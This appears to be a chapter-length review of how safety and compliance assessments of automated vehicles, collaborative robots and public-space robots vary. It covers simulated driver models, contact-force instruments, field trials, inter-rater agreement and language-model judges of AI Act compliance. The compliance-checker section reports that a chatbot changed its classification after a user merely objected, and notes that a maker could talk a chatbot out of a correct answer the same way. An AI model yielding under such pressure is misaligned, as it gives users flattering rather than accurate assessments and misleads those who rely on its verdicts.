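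In scenarios where the vehicle ahead brakes, the simplification similar to the regulation's mostly hid failures. It replaces the vehicle's actual braking with its average. Suppose a car slows from 20 m/s to 4 m/s in four seconds, braking at 6 m/s² for the first two seconds and at 2 m/s² for the next two. It travels 40 m. If it brakes at the average of 4 m/s² throughout, it travels 48 m. This gives the driver behind an extra 8 m, which may be enough to turn a crash into a pass.

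More parameters generally helped, and for braking scenarios the version with five mathematically derived parameters did best throughout. But each extra parameter makes it harder to cover all the combinations and to estimate how likely they are. The best choice also varied with the driver and the pass mark, so a simplification that works for one vehicle may not work for another. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require makers to justify their choice of parameters. This seems sensible and would take little work, because a maker that has the recordings can run some of them unsimplified and compare the results.

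### Foreseeable by whom, preventable by how many

An assessor has to decide whether a situation was foreseeable before asking whether a collision was preventable. An earlier study, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023), treated a scenario as foreseeable if it falls within a range that traffic rarely leaves. The study estimated this range from 63 hours of driving, which included 297 cut-ins. One method fitted a smooth curve to all the cut-ins, and the other extrapolated from the 10% in which the other car was slowest relative to the test car. Both methods were used to estimate the slowest foreseeable cut-in for a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h.

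| How often traffic may fall outside the range | Curve through all cut-ins | Extrapolation from the slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 70 km/h | 81 km/h |
| Once in 100 hours | 10 km/h | 42 km/h |

A car that cuts in at 60 km/h is unforeseeable according to the first row and foreseeable according to the second. At 75 km/h, the two methods disagree even with the same threshold. The second row is also uncertain, because the team estimated what happens once in 100 hours from only 63 hours of data. The thresholds were examples, and the team notes that a large fleet might need a much stricter one.

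The study also varied the reference driver's reaction time, with an average of 0.92 s and a standard deviation of 0.28 s, because even skilled drivers' reaction times vary. A collision counted as preventable if the simulated driver avoided it in at least half of the runs. In the invented cut-in at 15 m, a driver who brakes at the study's maximum of 6 m/s² has to react within 0.67 s to avoid a collision. The simulated driver would react that quickly in about 18% of runs, so the crash would count as unpreventable. If a regulator lowered the threshold to one run in ten, the same crash would count as preventable.

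De Gelder and Op den Camp wrote in 2023 that estimated preventability "strongly depends on the chosen human driver model". This was a reasonable expectation, but they had not tested it because they ran only one model. Their 2024 simulations, which used four models, support it.

Assessors must also choose whether to compare the vehicle with the driver in each scenario or over all of them. The simulated driver crashed in 24 of 10,000 cut-ins. If an automated vehicle crashed in 20, all of which the driver would have avoided, it would pass on the overall rate but have 20 preventable crashes in a scenario-by-scenario comparison. That comparison is closer to the wording of Regulation 157, but the overall rate better reflects what matters for road safety. Families of the people in those 20 crashes might not accept the overall rate as a reason to pass the vehicle.

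### Traffic that reacts and traffic that does not

The other road users in a simulation also follow a model. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), describes several levels of realism. In the simplest simulations, the other vehicles follow fixed paths, often copied from recordings. In more advanced simulations, they adjust their speed to the vehicle in front, and in some they also change lanes. The most detailed simulations model how drivers take in information, so the simulated drivers can be distracted or make mistakes.

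Replaying other cars' recorded paths can create crashes that would not happen on a road. Suppose an automated car slows by 5 m/s for a pedestrian whom the original driver had ignored. A replayed car 10 m behind continues at its recorded speed and hits it two seconds later, whereas a car that reacted to the one ahead would have slowed down too. Simulated drivers that do react can cause the opposite error. If they always keep their distance and never push into a gap, they make merging look easier than it is. Realistic-looking paths do not fix this because, as Wang and colleagues note, a simulated driver can move like a human and still respond badly to the vehicles around it.

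Changing the simulated traffic can also change which system scores best. When Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) put more realistic road users into the nuPlan benchmark, the planners' scores fell and their rankings changed. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies use the same traffic model as well as the same scoring rules.

Fixed paths are less of a problem for the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied, because the other car had already begun to cut in and its driver would have had little time to respond to someone braking behind. Other drivers' reactions matter more in longer simulations.

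### Wet roads, late detection and rare events

Simulation is very good at isolating causes. De Gelder and Op den Camp gave four drivers exactly the same 3,620 cut-ins, which would be impossible on a motorway. Road testing is also slow. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that an automated vehicle would have to drive 6.62 billion km to prove, from fatal accidents alone, that it is about twice as good as human drivers in Germany.

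But a simulation includes only the conditions its builders put in. The braking values for model 1 assume a dry road with good grip. If a wet road halves the available braking to 3.8 m/s², even the driver who reacts after 0.5 s needs about 18 m in the invented cut-in and crashes. The regulation allows assessors to add road friction as a parameter but does not require it, so one laboratory could call the crash preventable while another that included the rain could excuse it.

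The simulated drivers also receive the other car's position and speed directly. In the 2024 study, the car could see every vehicle within 100 m. A real vehicle has to detect the other car first, and spray from a lorry could easily delay this by half a second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap would shrink by 5 m in that time. A test that feeds perfect positions to the vehicle's planning software would leave out this delay, though one that also simulates the cameras and radar might reproduce it if the simulated spray were realistic.

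Finally, the share of scenarios a vehicle passes does not measure how often it would crash. Mattas and colleagues point out that requirements of the kind in Regulation 157 are easy to check but give little indication of how many accidents a system would prevent. If two vehicles each failed 10 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins, their scores would be identical, but a vehicle that failed in situations that come up every week would crash far more often than one that failed in situations most drivers never meet.

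## Physical tests of robots in laboratories and public places

A physical test runs the real robot on a real floor, but testers can run far fewer cases than in a simulation, and their instruments add errors. Tests of contact force have these problems too, even though ISO's limits in newtons give them an unusually clear pass mark.

### Driving a robot into an artificial body part

A collaborative robot works beside people without a fence, so its maker has to show that a collision would not hurt them too much. Testers do this with an instrument that imitates part of the body. Using the design that Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022) describe in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, a test goes roughly like this:

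1. The tester picks a place where the robot could hit or trap somebody and fixes the instrument there.
2. The tester fits a spring about as stiff as the body part and covers it with rubber or foam to represent soft tissue.
3. The robot moves along a set path at a set speed and hits the padding.
4. A sensor records the force at least 1,000 times per second, and a filter removes fast vibrations. A pressure-sensitive film can show how the force spreads over the contact area.
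5. The tester compares the first peak with the limit for impact. If the robot keeps pressing, the tester compares the steady force with the limit for clamping.

The choice of spring matters a great deal. In the spring model behind the speed limits in ISO/TS 15066, a collision of energy *E* with a spring of stiffness *k* gives a peak force of

$$F=\sqrt{2Ek}$$

An impact of 0.5 joules produces a peak force of 200 N on a measuring device with a 40 N/mm spring, the stiffness ISO/TS 15066 assigns to the forearm. With the 75 N/mm spring used for the hand, the peak is 274 N, so a tester who forgot to change the forearm spring before testing the hand would get a reading 27% too low. Softer and thicker padding also lowers the peak. Zimmermann and colleagues found that pads of the same nominal hardness compressed differently and could be foam in one manufacturer's device and rubber in another's.

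How the instrument is mounted can also change whether a robot passes, because an instrument bolted to a table cannot recoil as a person often can. Take the earlier example of a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg, and a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg. In the spring model of ISO/TS 15066, the force on a chest that is free to move is √(40/55), or 85%, of the force on one that is held still. A reading of 300 N on the bolted instrument therefore corresponds to about 256 N on a free chest. The impact limit for the chest is 280 N, so the robot fails on the raw reading and passes on the corrected one. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), a review of 68 studies, reports that ISO's published test method includes a correction for this, but that the correction accounts only for inertia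 and not for how living tissue deforms.

Results also depend on the robot's pose, speed and tool. The arm's effective mass changes with its pose, so contact at the same speed can be gentle in one pose and hard in another. In the spring model, force is proportional to speed, so a robot moving 10% faster than the test report states hits with 10% more force. The shape of the tool affects pressure more than force. Hartmann and colleagues report that flat pressure films do not follow the shape of sharp or curved tools, and that the film can bulge and show false peaks.

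### Three devices and several laboratories

Zimmermann and colleagues tested three commercial instruments at a German institute for occupational safety. They hit each one with a pendulum of known energy, five times per setting, and also with a motor-driven rod. With the pendulum, readings from repeated hits on the same device had an average standard deviation of between 0.4% and 1.4%. Readings from different devices with the same settings differed by about 5% on average and by up to 10%. A laboratory that owns only one instrument would not notice these differences between devices.

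The instrument with the heaviest moving parts, about 1.5 kg, also overshot in fast movements, with peaks 10% to 25% above the steady force. Reading too high is the safer error, but it could lead a factory to slow down a robot that already met the limit.

*Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021), an information sheet from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), gives a similar spread of 5% to 10%. It describes work at the same institute, so it is probably not independent confirmation. DGUV states that a manufacturer sells the institute's instrument design under licence, so the institute also has an interest in the subject. Zimmermann and colleagues did not name the three makers, so readers cannot tell whether their instruments included that design.

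Comparing measuring devices on one test bench does not capture differences between the people who mount them or between the robots that hit them. Two groups have run comparisons between laboratories. Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests*, examined how much results vary when laboratories perform the same force and pressure test under slightly different conditions. Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur (2021), in *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems*, proposed three rounds of comparison and tested them in a case study. They wanted to harmonise practice because there was no uniform measuring procedure. ISO (2023) has since published one, ISO/PAS 5672, which also specifies the instruments' characteristics.

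Hartmann and colleagues describe the differences between certified devices as "extreme variances", citing Scibilia and colleagues and Zimmermann. That seems too strong for the Zimmermann comparison, which found differences of 5% to 10% within one institute. Hartmann and colleagues give more detail about the pressure measurements by Scibilia and colleagues, in which the films gave widely scattered results when the robot carried a cylindrical tool. A verdict based on pressure is therefore probably less reproducible than one based on force.

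### What the spread does to a verdict

ISO 5725, the standard behind the model of laboratory bias and random error introduced earlier, gives a formula for combining the two kinds of variation:

$$s_R^2=s_L^2+s_r^2$$

Here *s*ᵣ is the standard deviation for repeatability, *s*_R is the one for reproducibility, and *s*_L is the standard deviation of the laboratories' biases.

Suppose the limit is 140 N and a robot's true contact force is 130 N, so it should pass. Repeated tests have a standard deviation of 5 N, and laboratories' biases have one of 10 N. Then

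$$s_R=\sqrt{10^2+5^2}\approx 11.2\ \text{N}$$

If the errors are normally distributed, a randomly chosen laboratory gets a reading above 140 N, and fails the robot, about 19% of the time. A laboratory without bias has only the 5 N error and fails it about 2% of the time. If the maker sends the robot to two laboratories chosen at random, there is a 30% chance that one passes it and the other fails it.

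Repeating the test more times in the same laboratory hardly helps. The average of 25 runs still exceeds the limit in 16% of laboratories, because averaging reduces the 5 N variation between runs but not the 10 N variation between laboratories. Averaging one run from each of three laboratories reduces the risk of exceeding the limit to about 6%.

Passing a robot that exceeds the limit is worse for workers than failing one that complies. A robot with a true force of 150 N would pass 19% of the time. A laboratory could reduce this risk by accepting only readings below about 122 N, so that a robot exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time. But it would then fail the 130 N robot in roughly three tests out of four.

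The numbers are invented but plausible. At 130 N, a 5% to 10% difference between instruments is 6.5 to 13 N, and differences in mounting or contact point could add to that.

### Protocols for the test, and confusion about the rules

The EU-funded project COVR, short for "being safe around collaborative and versatile robots in shared spaces", wrote step-by-step test protocols and put them in a free online toolkit. It organised them by "safety skill", meaning what the robot has to do to keep people safe. For the skill of limiting the energy of a collision, *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* covers a body part trapped against an obstacle, and *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) covers one that can move away. A tester who follows these protocols has to decide, before measuring anything, whether the body part could move away.

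COVR's *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021) also describes the misuse to plan for, in which an operator reaches into a closing gripper to straighten an object and the gripper traps the hand between the object and one jaw. Without this description, one tester might measure the force between the empty jaws while another might measure it with an object in place.

The protocols leave room for local judgement. COVR's *Limit physical Interaction energy* (2021), which covers bystanders who bump into an exoskeleton, warns that users may have to adapt the procedure to their application and the applicable rules. Two laboratories can therefore adapt the protocol in different ways and both report that they used it. Their results are comparable only if they also report what they changed.

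LIAISON, a project at Leiden University, asked toolkit users and others in robotics where the standards caused trouble, and whether it would help to pass their answers on to the people who write standards. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *D1.2 Report on usefulness of LIAISON*, combined a survey with polls at workshops. On experience with standards, they had 26 respondents, who could evidently choose more than one answer:

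- 70% applied several standards to their devices.
- 45% said that their robot did not fit the standard's category.
- 40% did not know whether their robot was a medical device.

The last two answers matter most for comparability. Developers who classify similar robots differently will look up different standards and test for different things, however carefully they measure. The networks of robot companies that worked with LIAISON said that small, young firms often lacked the legal knowledge to work out which classification and standards applied to their robots.

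The percentages are unreliable because few people answered the survey, the number of respondents varied from question to question, and those who took part may have had more trouble with standards than those who did not. For one question, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch report 27 respondents, but the percentages fit 29. They also judge their own project, LIAISON, to have been "highly useful". None of the reported questions tested whether two laboratories using a COVR protocol would get the same result, so the survey provides evidence about confusion over the rules but not about the quality of the tests.

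### Three robots in a library, a park and an underpass

Outside factories, testers often have to devise criteria before they can test a robot. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes three years of assessments of a humanoid robot that recommends books in a library, a robot that picks up small litter in a park, and a robot that sweeps a pedestrian underpass. The panel included specialists in robotics, human-robot interaction, safety and business.

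The teams that deployed the robots proposed measures in four categories: doing the task, interacting with people, safety and economic viability. The panel revised these proposals at a workshop in December 2023, then watched each robot for one day in a controlled setting and one day in public. The leaders of the three robot projects sat on the panel, so the assessment was not fully independent. But setting the criteria in advance made it harder for a team to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

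| Robot | Controlled test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Dialogue score of 35.7% | Dialogue score of 43.2% |
| Park | Seven items missed in each of two runs | 16 of 23 items collected on grass, 15 of 15 on gravel |
| Underpass | 19 of 20 pieces of dirt removed, 13.5 m² per minute | Paper and glass removed, coffee spread around, about 14 m² per minute |

The table does not show which robot is best, because a dialogue score and a count of bottle caps have no common scale. It is also not good evidence that any robot improved. The two dialogue scores come from one conversation each, and the visitor in the public test did not use all the robot's functions. A robot that misses one item in ten would still collect 15 out of 15 about a fifth of the time, so that score on gravel is less impressive than it looks. The test conditions also differed, since some bottle caps had sunk into the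 grass while those on the gravel lay on the surface.

For the same 41-minute run on the grass, the panel counted 23 pieces of litter, while the robot team's internal report gave 219. The panel counted only the litter it had put down itself, including the seven pieces the robot missed. The internal report included everything the robot collected on the lawn, mostly cigarette butts that were already there, and the automatic classifier mistook some rotten leaves for butts. The larger number gives a rough idea of the workload in a real park, but only the smaller one can be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knew how many butts were on the lawn before the run.

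The safety tests had pass/fail criteria, and some applied to more than one robot. Both cleaning robots stopped when the panel pressed the emergency button. The sweeper also detected a standard black test cylinder and the edge of a staircase. Existing test pieces represent adults, so the experts made new ones for the park robot. These were a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole, and a shiny pipe representing the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera detected the objects in most trials but missed the grill leg in at least one. The camera was not a certified safety device, so protection depended on the bumper.

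The experts drove the robot into force-measuring instruments at 0.3 m/s, its target speed in autonomous mode. They also noted that it went faster under remote control and then exceeded the acceptable force. An assessor who tested only the autonomous mode could have approved it.

The panel ended the safety tests after the controlled phase because it judged that the robots had not changed. But Memmesheimer and colleagues also report that the robots were continuously developed and that nobody systematically recorded the software versions. An update can change how a robot brakes or what its camera recognises, so it is uncertain whether the safety results apply to the robots later used in public.

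Interaction with people was the hardest category to standardise. The three projects wrote a shared checklist, but many items did not suit a robot that people only walk past, and each project ended up with its own version. Panel members, not passers-by, filled in the questionnaires for the cleaning robots, so the scores reflect expert opinion.

Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that robots this different should share a procedure for choosing and documenting measures, always including safety, rather than a fixed set of measures. This is reasonable for measures of dialogue and litter, but the robots should share some fixed safety measures, because an emergency stop or a collision with a child's leg means much the same in a park as in an underpass.

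### Keeping a record that others can follow

Gaps like the missing software versions are common. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (Ortega, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) proposes that test software should automatically record the origin of every file. These records link files, such as a map or a video, to activities, such as a test run, and to the person, program or robot that carried them out. A reader can then trace a published result back to the run, settings and map that produced it.

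One demonstration used a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a given position in simulated rooms. The test system varied the obstacles and the sensor noise and saved the exact configuration of each run. If another team got a different success rate, it could check whether both teams had required the robot to get within the same distance of the goal to pass.

Physical tests need such records more, but the records are harder to make. Ortega and colleagues point out that real robots are often unique, set up locally, and sensitive to calibration and surroundings. Some settings are defaults that nobody wrote down, and others may be available only while the robot starts up. The demonstration ran entirely in simulation, so it does not show how much of this information a team could record during a test in a park. For a contact-force test, even a short record would help if it listed the spring,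 padding, mounting, contact point, pose, measured speed and software version.

An assessor can use a good record to see why two results differ, but still has to decide which measure is right. With such a record, it would have been clear at once why one report from Munich gave 23 items and another gave 219.

### Why testers run so few cases

Physical tests are most useful for revealing problems that nobody would have included in a model. A simulated lawn would probably not have had bottle caps pressed into the soil, and a simulated sweeper might have removed the coffee. In the library, an unstable network and background noise interfered with the robot's speech recognition. Instruments can also produce unexpected effects, such as the overshoot from a heavy moving plate. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard for industrial robots requires contact limits to be physically measured,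 not simulated or calculated, although engineers may use simulation to find likely collision points.

The number of collisions to test grows quickly. Ten contact points, four arm poses, three speeds and five repeats require 600 collisions for a single robot with a single tool, and the tester has to move the instrument for every new contact point. Testers therefore concentrate on the cases they expect to be worst, and two testers may disagree about which those are.

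Some tests would be unethical to run with real people, such as driving a robot at a five-year-old to see whether it stops. The panel therefore used a cloth-covered cylinder half a metre tall to represent the squatting child. Every laboratory can easily reproduce the cylinder and place it the same way, but it cannot run, wave its arms or suddenly stand up as a child might.

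## Experts, questionnaires and language models judging the same system

Much of compliance assessment consists of reading documents. An auditor who checks a robot against the AI Act relies largely on the maker's technical documentation, and an authority that approves an automated car reads a safety case. Several research teams have given the same hazard, document or question to different experts, online questionnaires or language models and compared the answers. Only some of these studies concern robots or vehicles, but assessing a robot's paperwork takes the same kind of judgement.

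### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 delivery robots and fail five each, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the robots, but only on passes, so a town that wants to keep unsafe robots off its pavements still doesn't know which ones are unsafe.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement the assessors would reach if each gave out the same numbers of passes and failures at random:

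$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

By chance, both would pass a robot 0.95 × 0.95 of the time and both would fail it 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.905 and

$$\kappa=\frac{0.90-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx-0.05$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the assessors had agreed on three of their five failures, raw agreement would have risen only from 90% to 96%, but kappa to 0.58.

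Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad systems in the sample. Two assessors who each pass 50 of 100 robots and agree on 90 have a kappa of 0.8. If they each passed 90 and still agreed on 90, their kappa would be about 0.44. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that assessors are unreliable when the sample contains very few bad robots.

For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of assessors, even if some of them skipped some systems:

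$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same system, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from the whole study. For the two assessors who each passed 95 robots, alpha is also about −0.05. Neither statistic measures whether the verdicts are correct, since two assessors who miss the same faulty brake agree perfectly.

### Twelve engineers and a driverless pod

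Under ISO 26262, the international standard on safety-related failures in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard for severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm) and controllability (how easily the driver or someone else could avoid that harm). A table converts the ratings into one of five levels. The lowest, QM, adds no special requirements, while levels A to D add increasingly strict ones.

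Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, tested whether experts arrive at the same level. Twelve engineers with experience of such assessments rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel. They worked in three groups of four, and some changed groups after rounds 1 and 3. Before round 3, the researchers gave them rules for rating severity and controllability, based on quantities such as speed and distance to the obstacle.

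| Round | Rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In round 2, one group concluded that a pod hitting a pedestrian called for no special requirements, while the other two groups chose the second-strictest level.

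Khastgir and colleagues report that the rules reduced variation, but the evidence is weak. The groups agreed on only one event, and only in the last round, when they had already discussed it three times. No group worked without rules throughout, so practice could explain the agreement. One group also seems to have rated the severity of that event higher than the others, which is possible because ISO's table can give the same level for different severity ratings. For a situation that arises on almost every drive, the table assigns level A both to light injuries that 90% of people could avoid and to severe injuries that 99% could avoid.

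The researchers wrote no rules for exposure because they expected every group to choose the highest class. But exposure ratings for the collision with a pedestrian varied more than the other two ratings.

Rules can also lead participants to agree on a bad rating. When a pod with strong brakes is less than 6 m and less than a second from an obstacle, the controllability table rates the pod as easier to control at 14 km/h than at 8 km/h. This looks like a mistake, since a slower pod needs less time to stop, but the participants were told not to question the rules.

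The experts may also have shared a bias. Higher levels make development more expensive, and Khastgir and colleagues write that this pushes the industry towards low ratings. Eleven of the twelve participants worked for carmakers or their suppliers. If they all had this bias, comparing their ratings would not reveal it.

### Safety cases and drone flights

Hazard ratings feed into safety cases, so reviewers of a safety case inherit these disagreements and can add their own. They may also use different methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that some practitioners had experience with counting elements of the argument, some with using performance indicators from operating data, and some with writing a separate argument about how much confidence the main argument deserves. A safety case that answers every objection on paper but has poor operating data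 could do well under one method and badly under another.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review the same four assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. One covered the part of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts the paths of other road users. The models scored each case from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as whether the argument is understandable and whether it withstands criticism. Their average scores were similar and near the middle of the scale, between 2.5 and 3.75. But they agreed on how to score each case only about as often as would be expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two assessors, was between −0.16 and 0.15 for every combination of criterion and prompt.

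The kappa values probably overstate the disagreement, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement and most of the averages were close to 3. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may agree more. Yu and colleagues compared the models only with each other, so their kappa values don't show how much two human reviewers would differ.

Drone flights go through a similar assessment. *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, sets out a risk method that sorts operations into six assurance levels and recommends safety objectives for each. Riskier surroundings require more evidence. For example, EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), an official text from the EU's aviation safety agency, calls for more evidence when a drone flies over a large city near an airport than when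 the same drone flies at a protected test range.

The same flight can be assigned different levels. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the consultancy Egis, gives an example of an operation that is at level III under version 2.0 of the method and at level IV under version 2.5. The level changes because of the population map. The assessor uses the highest density found in any square of the map, and the newer version has smaller squares. Suppose a drone crosses a square kilometre of farmland with 100 residents, 80 of whom live in a hamlet 200 m by 200 m. On a map with 1 km squares, the highest density is 100 people per km². On a map with 200 m squares, it is 2,000. Two careful assessors with different maps would therefore disagree about the risk on the ground, and they could find the reason by comparing maps.

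### Online compliance checkers

Small firms that cannot afford a lawyer can use free online tools meant to check a system against the AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them: eight questionnaires, two chatbots and two tools that analyse documents or test results. The researchers ran six invented scenarios through each of the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The scenarios included a CV-screening system, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, but no robot.

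The tools mostly help to classify a system. They have much less on the duties that follow.

| Part of the AI Act | Tools that cover each article, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices and high-risk classification (Articles 5 and 6) | 10 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to accuracy and cybersecurity (Articles 9 to 15) | 4 or 5 |
| Fundamental rights assessment and registration (Articles 27 and 49) | 3 |

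None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covers Articles 9 to 15. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a classification tool has served its purpose once it has classified a system. But a robot maker who stops at classification has not yet addressed the duty of accuracy, where most of the room for judgement lies.

The wording of a single question can decide the classification. One tool classifies a system as prohibited if the user says it performs "real-time biometric identification". Another tool's question specifies real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, which is much closer to what the Act prohibits. If the maker of a care robot that recognises residents by their faces answered truthfully, the first tool would classify the robot as prohibited, but the maker could answer no to the second tool's question.

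Given the same prompt, one chatbot called the system prohibited when running on GPT-4o and high-risk when running on GPT-5. Tao and colleagues considered high-risk correct. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The new answer was better, but a maker could persuade a chatbot to abandon a correct answer in the same way.

Assistants' answers do not always get worse when a user objects to them. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports a contest, run by a regulatory consultancy, in which eight assistants answered 110 questions about the AI Act. The assistants then repeated the test in a longer conversation, in which a simulated user warned that the first answer might contain errors. The weakest general-purpose assistant improved from 71% to 77% fully correct answers, and most of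 the others changed little.

The reports from the questionnaires also differed in length and in how much they hedged. One tool's reports averaged 46 words and another's 1,023. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", and this share ranged from 34% to 92% across tools. Some hedging is appropriate, because the answer can depend on facts the user never gave. But two readers of a heavily hedged report could easily reach different verdicts.

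Tao and colleagues chose not to set a definitive legal answer for each output, because the right answer depends on detailed facts and exceptions. The coverage counts therefore describe what the tools mention, not whether they are right. Two researchers coded the tools separately and settled their differences by discussion. They computed no agreement statistic because they considered the task light and the number of codes small. This is understandable with 12 tools, but some codes were debatable. For example, the two disagreed on whether a tool that displays its reasoning is being transparent about how it checks.

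### Five experts who liked almost everything

TERE4AI is an open-source tool that reads a system's documentation, works out its risk level under the AI Act and writes requirements tailored to the system. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) applied it to a tool that ranks job applicants and another that analyses medical scans. Five experts in AI ethics rated 37 of the resulting requirements from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and clarity, and said whether each was specific to the system. The researchers counted a 4, a 5 or a yes as a high rating. A language model then rated the same 37 requirements.

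| Criterion | Majority of experts rated high | Pairs of experts who agreed on high or low | Alpha | Judge model agreed with majority | A judge that always answered "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 37 of 37 | 91% | −0.13 | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Completeness | 37 of 37 | 93% | −0.12 | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Clarity | 35 of 37 | 93% | 0.16 | 31 of 37 | 35 of 37 |
| Specific to the system | 36 of 37 | 92% | 0.15 | 30 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

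The experts could have broadly agreed and still produced negative alphas. One of them gave every requirement a 5 for correctness, while two gave mostly 4s. If one expert always gave a 5 and another always gave a 4, their scores would never match, whereas two scores drawn at random from all their scores would match about half the time. Their alpha over 37 requirements would therefore be about −0.97, even though both think every requirement is good.

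The high agreement between pairs is not very informative either. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues point out that high ratings were so common that pairs would have agreed about as often by chance. The experts evidently liked the output, but we cannot tell from these data whether they would recognise a bad requirement.

The judge model matched the majority perfectly on correctness and completeness, but rating all 37 requirements "high" would have produced the same result. On clarity and specificity, rating them all "high" would have matched the majority more often than the model did. A stronger test would include requirements with known errors, such as a wrong article or an invented duty, and count how many the experts and the model caught.

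Scoring a judge by its agreement with the majority can also penalise it for noticing a problem that most experts missed. The model marked seven requirements as not specific to the system, including all six that at least one expert had marked the same way. It got no credit for those six because the majority had accepted them or had not reached a decision. The model may have been right about them, although an example in the written guideline could have steered both it and the experts.

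The judge's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. The same model filters requirements inside TERE4AI, where it had rejected three batches. Nine requirements from those batches were in the sample, and when the model later rated them under the experts' guideline, it gave all nine high scores for correctness and completeness.

The experts disagreed more seriously about classification. All five considered the hiring tool high-risk. For the scan tool, which can predict characteristics of a patient's body, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had picked this system because its classification was contestable, so the split does not show how often experts disagree in general. But it matters far more than a disagreement over whether a requirement deserves a 4 or a 5, because classification determines whether the system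 may be sold.

The researchers recruited the experts, who were not lawyers, through their own network. A sixth expert rated only part of the sample, and the researchers decided after seeing the workbooks to leave those ratings out of the main results. This expert rated the clarity of nine of 17 requirements below 4, whereas each of the other five rated at most one of the same 17 that low. Including the sixth expert's ratings would not have changed any majority and would have moved alpha by at most 0.03.

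### Lawyers and language models reading the same documents

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models on documents that differed much more in quality. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as a traffic-safety monitor and an exam proctor. The prompts steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance with one article of the AI Act and the rest towards a breach. Six people with legal training, from a student to qualified attorneys, rated the excerpts, with three scoring each one from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high).

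Alpha among the legal experts was 0.65, which Marino and colleagues describe as moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Without one consistently harsh rater and one consistently lenient one, it would have been 0.79. Agreement among the ethicists who rated TERE4AI's output was lower, at −0.13, but this does not mean that the legal experts were more careful. Unlike the ethicists, they had clearly good and clearly bad documents to tell apart.

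The researchers then compared ten language models with the median of the three human scores. Agreement, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, ranged from 0.62 for o3 mini to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Gemini matched the median exactly for only 60% of the excerpts. Most of its misses were by one point, which the weighting hardly penalises. But if an assessor set the pass mark at 4, a one-point miss between 3 and 4 would reverse the verdict.

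Some models were lenient; o3 mini, for example, scored 54% of the excerpts above the human median and only 2% below it. Prompt wording also affected the scores. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" instead of "rigorous but fair", its average excess over the human scores fell from 0.46 to 0.13 points, but its weighted kappa also fell, from 0.78 to 0.72. The harsher prompt made GPT-4o stricter but no better at identifying which documents deserved lower scores.

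Agreement between the models also varied widely. Kappa was 0.45 between o3 and o3 mini, which come from the same company, and 0.92 between GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini, which come from different companies. The latter two were both about half a point too generous on average, so an assessor who took their agreement as confirmation would partly be confirming a shared bias.

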